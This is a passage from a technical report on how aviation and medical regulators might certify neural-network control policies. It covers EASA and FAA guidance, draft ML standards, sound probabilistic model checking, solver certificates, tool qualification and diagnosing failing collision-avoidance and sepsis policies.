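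EASA's concept papers already affect real applications, although they are not rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA uses them to write both special conditions for individual projects and Certification Review Items, which record how EASA and the applicant will settle a new issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as still being explored and names no approved system.

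### Evidence about how the network learned

EASA's guidance relies on "learning assurance", which assesses whether the developers found and corrected the errors in the learning process and whether the trained network performs well enough on unseen inputs. Learning assurance adds a cycle of data preparation, training and verification before the usual steps of installing software on an aircraft's computer and testing it there.

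Each step has numbered objectives. Objective LM-04, for example, is to provide a quantified limit on generalisation error, which is how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data. One simple way to estimate the error rate on new inputs is to test the network on independent cases, using the same formula to set the number of cases as for simulation runs. If developers test 18,445 cases, the error rate on further cases from the same source will be within one percentage point of the measured rate, with 95% confidence.

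A bound on generalisation error assumes that the situations met in use come from the same source as the test data. A policy can violate this assumption because its own actions can lead it into situations that hardly appear in the test data. The bound is still useful, but it does not show how often an encounter ends in a collision.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained by supervised learning before they enter service, and only where the assurance level of the network's components is below B. The level depends on the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. An applicant can't obtain a lower level by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

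EASA does not yet accept neural networks in functions whose failure could be catastrophic, where a very low computed probability would be most valuable. If dangerous encounters occur once per 1,000 flight hours, the limit for major failures allows one failure in 100 encounters. About 300 simulated encounters without a failure would be enough to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that a network meets this limit. The limit for catastrophic failures would require about three million.

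### What EASA's research projects tested

In the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. Mechanics use its estimates for maintenance on the ground. EASA reports that formal methods and supporting statistics produced concrete evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour that applies to key objectives in its concept paper.

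Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Suppose the network estimates that a bearing has 400 hours left. A verifier could prove that the estimate stays between 380 and 420 hours for all sensor readings within 1% of the measured ones. Robustness is a similar requirement for adverse conditions, such as a noisy sensor. A rule about intended behaviour might require that signs of greater wear never increase the estimate.

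These are all step-wise verification, which fits this network because its estimate has no effect on the next sensor reading. The project shows that EASA is willing to consider mathematical proof as evidence about a network, but it did not test whether EASA would accept an environment model. EASA also concluded that formal methods need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs, a problem that also limits cell-based bounds.

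The larger MLEAP project included a neural policy. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis carried out the project for EASA and delivered their final report in May 2024. EASA lists three use cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, inspecting aircraft from images, and using ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, to avoid collisions between drones.

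For all three, the consortium studied whether the data are complete and representative, how to guarantee generalisation, and how to verify that a network is robust. The tasks did not include computing the probability of a collision over a whole encounter. EASA (2024) says the project assessed several methods and tools and produced a general development process, which will support its rulemaking and its work on an industry standard.

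### A standard still in draft

EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the engineering organisation SAE International are developing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both EASA and the FAA recognise it, it could do for machine learning what ED-12C and DO-178C do for conventional software, and an applicant could prepare one set of evidence for both authorities.

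The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, set a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking.

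The first issue of the standard covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in service, up to assurance level C. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second issue. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, but it will be a gap analysis of what the standard lacks, and actual requirements will probably take longer.

The presentation also states that a network in service counts as software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This principle makes it harder to fit a computed probability into the approval process. Aviation engineers assign failure probabilities to parts that wear out, but not normally to software, because a program does the same thing every time it receives the same input. Software instead has an assurance level, which determines how much care its developers must take.

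Most neural policies give the same output every time they receive the same input, so a collision probability of 0.05 describes the network and its surroundings together. Under the draft standard, that probability would fit better in the safety assessment of the whole system, where engineers already work with probabilities, than in the verification of the network alone. The standard has no category for a network's failure rate, so it would have no place for the figure if an applicant presented it that way.

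### Copying a table or learning by trial and error

The restriction to supervised learning affects some neural policies more than others. In supervised learning, developers train a network on example inputs paired with the right answers. A network that replaces a table of collision-avoidance scores is trained on aircraft positions and speeds paired with the scores in the table, and its training ends before it enters service. Such a network appears to qualify under the wording of the draft scope.

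A network trained by trial and error has no labelled data set to inspect. Nobody gave the Racetrack networks, for instance, the right action for each position. The objectives for data quality therefore do not obviously apply to such a network. It generates its own experience in a simulator, so the simulator would need to be inspected instead.

Two networks with the same weights behave identically however they were trained, so the distinction can only be about the evidence available to a reviewer. If a network was trained to copy a table, the reviewer can measure how often it disagrees with the table. This measurement is useful but limited. If the network disagrees with the table in 1% of decisions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one disagreement in a 40-second encounter with one decision per second is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The disagreement rate doesn't show whether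 the disagreements are harmless or happen just when the aircraft are close together.

The table can also be wrong, as the design error behind the VerticalCAS policy showed, and a network that copies it perfectly will reproduce its errors. A closed-loop probability would therefore add evidence even for networks that the standard covers.

The boundary could also be easy to get around. A developer could train one network by trial and error, record its choices in millions of situations, and train a second network to copy them. The second network would be a product of supervised learning, and the draft scope specifies the learning method but not where the right answers come from. A reviewer would have good reason to object, since the only evidence that those answers are right might be the first network's training score.

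Even a network trained to copy a table may fail to qualify because of its assurance level. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory can cause a collision, so an authority might assign level A or B. The first issue of the standard would then exclude the network, however it was trained.

### The FAA starts from individual applications

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from real projects before it writes general rules. An applicant with a new kind of system uses the issue paper process to agree with the FAA on how to show compliance for that case. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and limits the first approvals to learned AI. The roadmap also recommends starting with functions that can do little harm.

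Collins and the FAA chose a Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes as a trial at level D, because the pilot always makes the decision. They agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, so its training resembles copying a table.

This is arguably the closest precedent for approving a neural policy, because the network recommends an action. However, the evidence consisted of documents and test results, and did not include a computed probability of harm over a flight. An approved issue paper establishes only how an applicant can show compliance and does not certify a product.

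The FAA may nevertheless be more receptive than EASA to probabilistic model checking. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process, and would prefer more evidence about the finished network. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones
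- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- expected error
- the statistical level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

A step-wise proof could provide evidence about sensitivity. Probabilistic model checking addresses behaviour, extending the idea from single outputs to their consequences. It also examines the finished network and needs no training records, which suits the FAA's preference.

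In June 2026 the US government's transport library released an FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), on work done between September 2021 and September 2024. The project evaluated verification methods for functions such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It also examined run-time assurance, which combines a monitor with a simpler backup controller. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and better ways to manage uncertainty in AI models. As a research report, it creates no new means of compliance.

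The FAA and EASA are trying to reduce their differences. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation. For now, an applicant may have to answer two separate sets of questions, EASA's about the learning process and the FAA's about the finished network.

### Dosing software in medicine

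Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions can fall outside the US legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A neural sepsis policy that recommended a vasopressor dose without giving reasons would probably not meet this condition, so its developer would need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

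Regulators set stricter requirements for software that adjusts treatment by itself. In 2019 the FDA created a category for controllers that automatically adjust insulin doses, and it requires clinical data showing how the device performs in the patients who will use it. Results from the diabetes simulator cannot replace these data. In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis but is not a policy, because it leaves the choice of treatment to doctors.

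These precedents suggest that a survival probability from a model such as ICU-Sepsis might help a developer justify a clinical trial, but it is much less likely to replace the trial.

### Where a computed probability would fit

EASA's objectives ask for several kinds of evidence, and probabilistic model checking could contribute to some of them. The codes in this table follow Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the concept papers:

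| What EASA asks for | What probabilistic model checking could contribute |
|---|---|
| Suitable performance measures, with results on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | A further measure, such as the probability of a collision per encounter. Independent test data would still be necessary. |
| A limit on generalisation error (LM-04) | No direct evidence, because this limit is about single outputs. |
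| Stability and robustness | Abstraction covers every input in a cell. Enumeration and sampling check only the inputs that the model produces. |
| Complete, accurate and representative data (DM-07, DM-08) | Nothing about the training data. |
| Proof that conversion for the aircraft's computer does not degrade the network (LM-06) | Strong evidence, if the analyst checks the converted network. |
| Explanations for developers and users | Little by itself, because a probability does not explain why the network chose an action. |

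The conversion objective may be the easiest place to start. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so it can run on a small onboard computer. This changes the scores slightly, so the converted network may choose a different advisory when two have almost equal scores. An analyst can run the same model check on both versions and compare the collision probabilities. Errors in the environment model would affect both results, so the comparison depends less on the model's accuracy than either probability does alone.

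Explainability is a bigger problem, because the method of Gros and colleagues treats the network as a black box. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that black boxes are unsuitable for safety systems if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA is less absolute. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects additional safety measures where people can't fully understand the network's internal logic. A low computed probability of failure might support the case for such measures, but it wouldn't answer the association's objection.

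An applicant can offer this kind of evidence. As *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes, EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. The applicant might have to qualify the model checker if nobody independently verifies its output.

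Current rules barely address the environment model. ICAO has standards for collision avoidance, but in most other applications, applicants have no official test of whether an MDP is accurate enough. There is also no agreed limit on the harm a network may cause when it works exactly as its developers trained it. EASA's September paper suggests that authorities ask which evidence they can review directly and which needs independent assessment. There is no standard answer yet for environment models.

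### Proposals for reinforcement learning

Researchers have drafted requirements that would fill part of this gap. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to systems trained by trial and error. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, guides developers through an iterative process that produces a structured safety argument. The paper demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding, a task much like Racetrack.

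Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose something closer to a rulebook. They assign each application a level from A to D according to the harm it could do and how independently it acts. The applicant must meet the requirements for that level and all lower ones. Two sets of requirements bear directly on model checking:

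| Level | Training environment | The policy's actions |
|---|---|---|
| D | The applicant declares that it fairly represents the real one | A list of actions in the most common states shows that none is forbidden |
| C | Evidence shows a good degree of similarity | The analysis also covers sequences of actions |
| B | The applicant has also identified and tested the main sources of uncertainty | The policy also never moves into a temporary "bad" state |
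| A | Training takes place in the real environment or a high-fidelity simulation, with all ranges of uncertainty tested | Safeguards also detect undesirable actions, with plans for what happens next |

Enumeration with a tool such as COOL-MC would supply much of the evidence about actions and sequences of actions. The requirements for the environment are harder to apply because Ribeiro and colleagues do not define "similar" numerically. An authority could define it by setting a limit on the total variation distance between the model's next-step probabilities and the real ones, but the applicant would then need enough data to estimate that distance.

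For neural networks at levels A and B, Ribeiro and colleagues would restrict operation to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has tested. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any policy with continuous inputs, because an aircraft will almost never return to exactly the same altitude and speed. A proof for whole cells would be a reasonable substitute, since it covers the points between the tests.

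The ban on temporary bad states is harder to reconcile with a probabilistic requirement. In the four-state sepsis example, the better policy sends 70% of patients through the middle state and achieves the highest possible survival probability, 0.86. If the middle state counted as bad, the ban would reject both this policy and the alternative, which sends 40% of patients there. A limit on the probability of death would at least distinguish between the two policies.

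## From a computed probability to an approval decision

A sound calculation gives the authority a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the probability of failure in the environment model. Comparing them with the acceptance threshold λ leads to one of three verdicts:

| Bounds | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| U ≤ λ | Pass | The failure probability is acceptable even if it is as high as U |
| L > λ | Fail | It is too high even if it is as low as L |
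| L ≤ λ < U | Undecided | The true value may lie on either side of λ |

If the requirement is a minimum probability of success, the policy passes when L is at or above that minimum and fails when U is below it.

### When the bounds leave the question open

Enumeration with a sound solver usually leaves L and U about a millionth apart, so undecided cases are rare. Using cells can leave them very far apart. For the drone 20 metres from a wall, cells two metres wide gave a U of 1. L is computed by assuming the best case at every step instead of the worst. A drone that moves closer to the wall may still be in the same cell, so the best-case calculation assumes it never gets nearer, and L is 0. With a threshold of 0.01, the drone's policy is undecided, although its true failure probability is about 0.0003.

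The applicant has to show that the design meets the rules, so an undecided policy, like a failing one, gets no certificate. A failing policy needs retraining or a relaxed requirement, but an undecided one may need only a better analysis. The authority can ask for smaller cells, or for more data if the policy is undecided because the transition probabilities are uncertain.

The regulator can also ask for simulated runs from the cell with the highest bound. Suppose the upper bound U on the failure probability is 0.06 and the permitted limit λ is 0.04. If 500 of 10,000 runs fail, the 95% interval is about 0.046 to 0.054, which is above λ, so the policy does not meet the limit. If 200 fail, the interval is about 0.017 to 0.023. The bound is then probably loose, and repeating the analysis with smaller cells is worth the computing time.

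The regulator could also approve the policy only for starting cells whose bound is at most λ. This is sound because a cell's bound covers everything that may happen after the start, including later moves into cells with higher bounds.

Regulators who accept sampling results need a rule about repeated tests, because even a valid confidence interval sometimes misses the true value. An applicant whose policy fails slightly too often could rerun the test with new random numbers until it passed. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the policy, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 20 tests is about 40%.

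D'Argenio and colleagues face a similar problem when they test batch after batch of policies without knowing how many batches there will be. They give each batch a fixed fraction of the error allowance that remains. An authority could do the same with resubmissions. If the total allowance is 2.5% and the fraction is one half, the first attempt gets 1.25%, the second 0.625% and so on, and the sum never exceeds 2.5%.

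### A solver that stops too early

These verdicts depend on reliable bounds, but some widely used solvers do not return a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure. The standard way to solve the equations of a large Markov chain is value iteration. The program gives every failure state the value 1 and every other state 0. It then repeatedly replaces each non-failure state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values, so the values rise towards the true probabilities. Traditionally, the program stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance.

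Consider a state in which, at every step, the system stays put with probability 0.9999, fails with probability 0.00005 and succeeds with probability 0.00005. Failure and success are equally likely and one of them must eventually happen, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first step gives

0.9999 × 0 + 0.00005 × 1 + 0.00005 × 0 = 0.00005

Because the value has changed by only 0.00005, a program with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops and reports 0.00005 as the failure probability. An authority with a threshold of 0.01 would then approve a policy that fails half the time. Models with short time steps and rare events can easily contain states that cause this error.

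A smaller tolerance helps here but does not work for every model. After n steps the value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ), so with a tolerance of one in a million the program runs for about 39,000 steps and reports 0.49. If the state stayed put with probability 0.999999, the program would stop too early even with that tolerance. Some programs measure the change relative to the current value, and with a relative tolerance of 0.0001 such a program stops after about 6,900 steps and reports 0.25. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) notes that most probabilistic model checkers use one in a million by default, and that this figure has no formal relation to the error in the result.

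Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so apart from rounding it always underestimates. An underestimate can lead to a wrong approval if the requirement is a limit on the probability of failure, but only to a wrong rejection if it is a minimum probability of survival. Computing the probability of success too takes little extra computation and can expose such an error. In the example, the program would also return 0.00005 for success, so two probabilities that should add up to 1 would add up to 0.0001.

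The same weakness affects Pmax, the best result any policy could achieve. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues) presents a small model in which the best policy reaches the goal with probability 2/3. On a version with 41 states, simple value iteration in two leading tools, Storm and mcsta, gave 0.500, so a network that reached the goal with probability 0.5 would have appeared optimal.

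Two other standard methods, policy iteration and linear programming, give exact answers in theory. On large enough versions of the model, every implementation that used ordinary rounded arithmetic returned a wrong answer. Storm returned the correct answer when it calculated with exact fractions, but it took longer.

### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by running a second calculation that starts from 1 instead of 0. Its values fall towards the true probability, and the program stops only when the values from the two calculations are close. In the example, the second calculation gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.9999ⁿ) after n steps.

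After one step the bounds are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so the authority can't yet decide. After about 200 steps the lower bound passes 0.01 and the authority can reject the policy. Bringing the bounds within a millionth of each other takes about 138,000 steps, but the authority doesn't need that precision to decide.

The upper calculation can get stuck if a network stays in one state for ever. The equation for that state is x = x, which any number solves, so a value that starts at 1 never falls. The program therefore has to first find the states in the chain that can never lead to failure and set their values to 0. For Pmax, it also has to merge groups of states in which some policy could circle for ever.

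Rounding is another source of error, because a computer may round a lower bound up past the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) presents an implementation that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The paper also proves that the low-level code returns correct bounds, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, whose small core accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

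The verified code was built into the model checker mcsta and run on 49 test problems from a standard collection, each with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions. The proof doesn't cover the parts of mcsta that read the model and simplify it before this code runs.

Kohlen and colleagues give two examples of errors that such proofs can prevent. The published pseudocode of another sound method contained an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models, and mcsta's unverified interval iteration for expected rewards never reaches an answer for some inputs. Less common calculations carry similar risks. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) compares ways to compute conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a crash given that a sensor has failed, and reports that one method gave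 wrong results on 171 benchmarks.

### Checking an answer without repeating the search

An authority doesn't have to trust the solver if the applicant supplies a certificate with the answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates for finite models that resemble the ones described earlier for continuous systems.

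To prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, the applicant lists a number x(s) for every state s. Failure states get 1, and every other state's number must be at least the expected number one step later. Each x(s) is then an upper bound on the probability of failure from s, however the applicant found it.

In the example, the number for the troublesome state has to satisfy 0.9999x + 0.00005 ≤ x:

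| Claimed bound x | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.000099995 | Rejected |
| 0.4 | 0.40001 | Rejected |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Accepted, and exact |
| 0.6 | 0.59999 | Accepted, but loose |

One multiplication exposes the false answer of 0.00005, whereas interval iteration needed thousands of steps to settle on the right one.

Lower bounds need more than the reverse inequality. If a state is stalled, meaning its only successor is itself, the claim "success has probability 1" would pass, because the average of its successors' values is also 1. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a second list, r(s), which limits how many steps away the target is. Target states get 0, and every other state's r(s) must be at least one more than the smallest r among its successors. For a stalled state, r(s) would have to be at least r(s) + 1, which is impossible for a finite number, so the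 checker rejects any claim above zero. An applicant who has to prove that survival is at least 0.85 needs this longer certificate.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved a separate checking program correct in Isabelle/HOL. Together, their two best methods solved and certified about nine in ten test cases. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding, so they rounded in the safe direction and made the values change more gradually. Producing a certificate with exact arithmetic usually took less than twice as long as solving the problem alone, and the verified check then roughly doubled that time.

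The verified checker usually took under 30 seconds for models of up to a million states. The sepsis chain has only 717 states, so it would be easy to check. Certificate generation usually timed out on models with more than ten million states, so the largest Racetrack map, with almost 150 million, is probably too large to certify. The checks also revealed bugs in Chatterjee and colleagues' own additions to Storm during development.

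*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to several requirements at once, including requirements that some behaviour keep recurring. This would suit an authority that wants one policy to meet separate limits on collisions and needless alerts.

### Qualifying the tool

Aviation has rules for software that produces evidence. The standard DO-330, known as ED-215 in Europe, describes tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its role. An applicant has to qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required activity if nobody verifies its output. How much evidence this takes depends on the damage the tool could do:

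- A tool that writes part of the airborne software could insert an error. If the software is at assurance level A, the tool needs tool qualification level 1, the most demanding.
- A verification tool can only miss an error. It usually needs level 5, which mainly requires evidence that the tool does what its user needs.
- If the applicant also uses the verification tool's result to justify skipping other work, the tool needs level 4 for software at assurance levels A and B. This adds some evidence about how its developers built it.

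A model checker is a verification tool, so level 5 would normally apply. An applicant who wanted to use a low computed probability to justify dropping flight tests or reviews might need level 4. The program that converts the trained network into code for the aircraft is in the most demanding group.

Certificates could considerably reduce the work of tool qualification. If an independent program uses them to verify every answer the model checker gives, there is much less reason to qualify the model checker itself. The applicant could instead qualify the checking program, which is smaller and changes less often.

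DO-333, or ED-216, is the supplement on formal methods. It allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests under three conditions. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the applicant must justify the method's soundness and every assumption, and the method must never declare a property true when it may be false. When the property is a limit on the probability of failure, value iteration with the usual stopping rule violates the third condition, while interval iteration with safe rounding meets it. Statistical model checking doesn't strictly meet it, because a stated fraction of its answers may be wrong, so an applicant would have to present its sampling as test evidence.

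AI systems that write machine-checkable proofs could make verified software cheaper to produce. Their proofs could plausibly cover the parts of verified model checkers that are still unverified, such as the code that reads a model from a file. The proof assistant would reject a flawed proof whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

A certificate checker needs a proof that it never accepts a false bound, which is stronger than a proof that it can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. People would still have to read the theorem and confirm that it states what the authority needs.

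### Whether the checked network is the one in service

A network usually changes between training and service. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on networks trained by supervised learning, distinguishes the trained network from the executable version that runs on the aircraft. Developers may store the weights with fewer digits, remove unused neurons or rewrite the network for different hardware.

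For a finite model, an analyst can query both versions in every state of the original chain. If they always choose the same action, the chains are identical and the computed probability applies to both. If they disagree in some set of states D, the analyst can compute P=?(◇ D), the probability that the original system ever enters D. Both systems behave identically until then, so their failure probabilities can't differ by more than P(◇ D). If the trained network fails with probability 0.005 and enters D with probability 0.002, the version in service fails with probability at most 0.007, which still meets a threshold of 0.01.

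For continuous inputs, the analyst needs a margin instead. Suppose the conversion changes each action's score by at most 0.001. Two actions can then swap places only where their scores are within 0.002 of each other. For each cell, the analyst can add to the set of possible actions every action that comes within 0.002 of the top score at some point in the cell. The bound then covers the policy both before and after conversion.

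The fallback rule for unavailable actions can affect an approval decision more than rounding does. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), when a network chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order instead. In the four-state sepsis example, one network chose a0 at the start and the unavailable a1 in the middle state. Its survival probability was 0.3 under the stricter rule of Gros and colleagues. COOL-MC would replace a1 with a0, compute a survival probability of 0.86 and pass the network.

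Either result is correct if the system in service follows the same rule. But a hospital system that stops and calls a doctor, or repeats the previous dose, follows a different policy from the one COOL-MC checked. The alphabetical rule also makes the result depend on the treatments' names. If a network chose an unavailable action at the start, COOL-MC would substitute a0 and compute 0.86, but if the names of the two treatments were swapped, it would substitute the worse one and compute 0.32.

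A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can't detect differences in the scaling of inputs, the rule for tied scores or the fallback. The fingerprint should therefore cover the whole program that turns measurements into actions.

### Running the check or reviewing it

The authority can run the model check itself or review the applicant's run. Repeating the run would reveal a wrong setting, a faulty tool or a misreported result, but it takes staff, access to the network and sometimes days of computing, as was the case for the VerticalCAS bound. Reviewing the settings, logs and qualification records takes much less work, but the reviewer relies on the applicant for everything the records leave out. Neither option makes the environment model independent of the designer.

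For enumeration, checking a certificate gives the authority most of the benefit of a new run for a fraction of the work. The certificate proves a bound for a given chain, so the authority also has to confirm that the chain matches the network. It can do this by querying the network in each state and comparing the resulting transitions with the environment model. For the sepsis policy, the whole check takes 717 queries and one pass through the certificate.

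Simulated runs have no such certificate, but the authority can supply the seed (starting number) for the random number generator after the applicant has deposited the network's fingerprint. This prevents the applicant from selecting a lucky set of runs. It also makes every run reproducible, so the authority can repeat a random sample and compare the results. If the applicant misreported 1% of the runs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one misreported run.

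Such spot checks work much better for a threshold of 0.01 than for a threshold of one in a million. In three million runs, a single concealed failure could change the verdict, and repeating 300 of them would almost certainly miss it.

*iSMC* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a client with a small computer uses a powerful server it doesn't trust. After solving the problem, the server takes part in a certification procedure that shows, with a high probability chosen by the client, that its answer is correct. An authority could use this procedure to check a result from an applicant's computer without repeating the work. But the tool handles a logic without probabilities, so it can't yet check a PCTL property.

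### Conditions on the approval

When approval is based on a model, the operational design domain should be no wider than the conditions the model covers and the analyst checked. The VerticalCAS model, for example, has one intruder that accelerates by at most g/8, so approval based on it wouldn't cover two intruders, or a fighter aircraft that manoeuvres harder. ICU-Sepsis describes adults, so it is a poor basis for approving a policy for children.

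Monitors can detect when the system leaves these conditions. Agogino and colleagues describe monitors that check whether inputs are within acceptable limits, whether the environment matches the assumptions, and whether outputs meet their requirements. A monitor must not interfere with the system it observes.

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup each plan a route. A separate program predicts the intruder's path and the outcome of each route, then selects a route. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network.

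The authority should set the threshold for the network, monitor and backup together, because switching to the backup changes the policy. The backup can also fail, and a late switch may leave it in a situation it can't handle. If the monitor decides from the current state alone, the analyst can treat all three components as a single policy and check it as before. If the backup stays in control after the first alarm, the model also needs a variable for whether an alarm has happened, which can double the number of states.

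Service data can then test the model. In the VerticalCAS model, pilots accelerate against an advisory 20% of the time. If the true figure were 25%, a standard one-sided test would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 590 independent observations. Seconds within an encounter aren't independent, so it would be safer to take one second from each of 590 encounters. At one encounter per 1,000 flight hours, this would require about 590,000 flight hours across the fleet.

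Testing the final probability directly takes longer. To support a limit of one failure per thousand encounters with 95% confidence, the fleet would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or three million flight hours. A limit of one in a million would require three billion flight hours. For rare failures, an authority will therefore learn far sooner from data about the model's assumptions than from counting accidents.

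Failures can still reveal a bad model quickly. If the computed upper bound is one in a thousand per encounter, the chance of at least two failures in the first 100 encounters is about 0.5%. Two early failures would be a good reason to suspend the approval, even though the sample is small.

The authority can also decide in advance which findings would end the approval. The better policy in the four-state sepsis example meets its threshold of 0.85 only if survival from the middle state is at least about 0.786. The approval could name that figure and require the hospital to report outcomes for patients in that state. The policy would still pass if the survival rate were 0.79 instead of the assumed 0.80. If the data showed a rate below 0.786, the approval would lapse until the applicant had a better policy or the authority had accepted a lower threshold.

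## Finding where and why a policy fails

An authority can stop once model checking shows that a policy misses the threshold, but the applicant then has to decide what to change. The same calculation provides much of the information for that decision, because it produces a failure probability for every state, including the initial one.

### From a failed check to a faulty decision

A map of these probabilities, like the coloured grids from the Racetrack experiments, is the natural place to begin. It doesn't show how often the system visits each state, though, and a state that leads to failure half the time hardly matters if one run in a million gets there. The share of all failures that pass through a state s is

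P(reach s) × P(fail from s) / P(fail from the start)

In the four-state sepsis example, 70% of patients reach the middle state under the better policy and 20% of those die, which accounts for every death (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). Under the worse policy, 68% of patients die, but only 40% reach the middle state, so it accounts for about 12% of deaths (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.68 ≈ 0.12). The other deaths come straight after the first treatment, so a better drug for the middle state would prevent few deaths under this policy.

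Designers can also look at the most probable path to failure. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. If a program gives each transition with probability p the length −ln p, adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the most probable path is the shortest one. Standard shortest-path algorithms can find it quickly.

A single path to failure may not be typical of how the policy fails. Suppose one path has a probability of 0.001, while 500 slight variations on another each have a probability of 0.0001. The search returns the first path, although the variations account for 98% of the failures. Extracting many paths and grouping the similar ones is safer.

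If the model is too large to enumerate, designers can study the simulated runs that failed, but there may be very few. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how to find more by using reinforcement learning to search a simulator for likely failures. Its test case is ACAS X.

Maps and paths show where things go wrong, but the mistake may have come earlier, as when a Racetrack car is already going too fast to stop. To find the mistake, a designer can compare each of the policy's actions with the best one available. Let V*(s) be the highest success probability that any policy can achieve from s, and let Q*(s, a) be the success probability if the system takes action a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The loss at s is V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)). If every run eventually ends, the losses add up to the policy's whole shortfall:

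best achievable success − policy's success = Σₛ (expected visits to s) × (loss at s)

To see why, imagine a system that follows the policy for n steps and then switches to the best possible actions. Delaying the switch by one step lowers the success probability by exactly the average loss at that step.

Suppose the middle state of the sepsis example also offered a treatment a1 with a survival probability of 0.5, and a policy chose a0 at the start and then a1. Its survival probability would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is 0.21 below the best achievable 0.86. A map would show this shortfall at the start, even though a0 is the right choice there and its loss is zero. The loss in the middle state is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and 70% of patients reach that state, so it accounts for the whole shortfall (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). The designer therefore needs to change only the second decision.

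### Late pilots and split advisories in ACAS X

ACAS X, whose development the FAA led, is the closest industrial precedent for this kind of diagnosis. It uses a table of scores instead of a network. But an optimisation program computed the table, so, as with a trained network, engineers can't trace its advisories back to written rules.

In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, checked an early published version of the table. Their model begins 40 seconds before two aircraft reach the same horizontal position. Both aircraft change their vertical speeds at random. After a first advisory to climb or descend, the pilot has a 1/6 probability of starting to follow it in each second, so the average delay is five seconds. With heights and speeds rounded to a grid, the model has about 4.8 million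 states.

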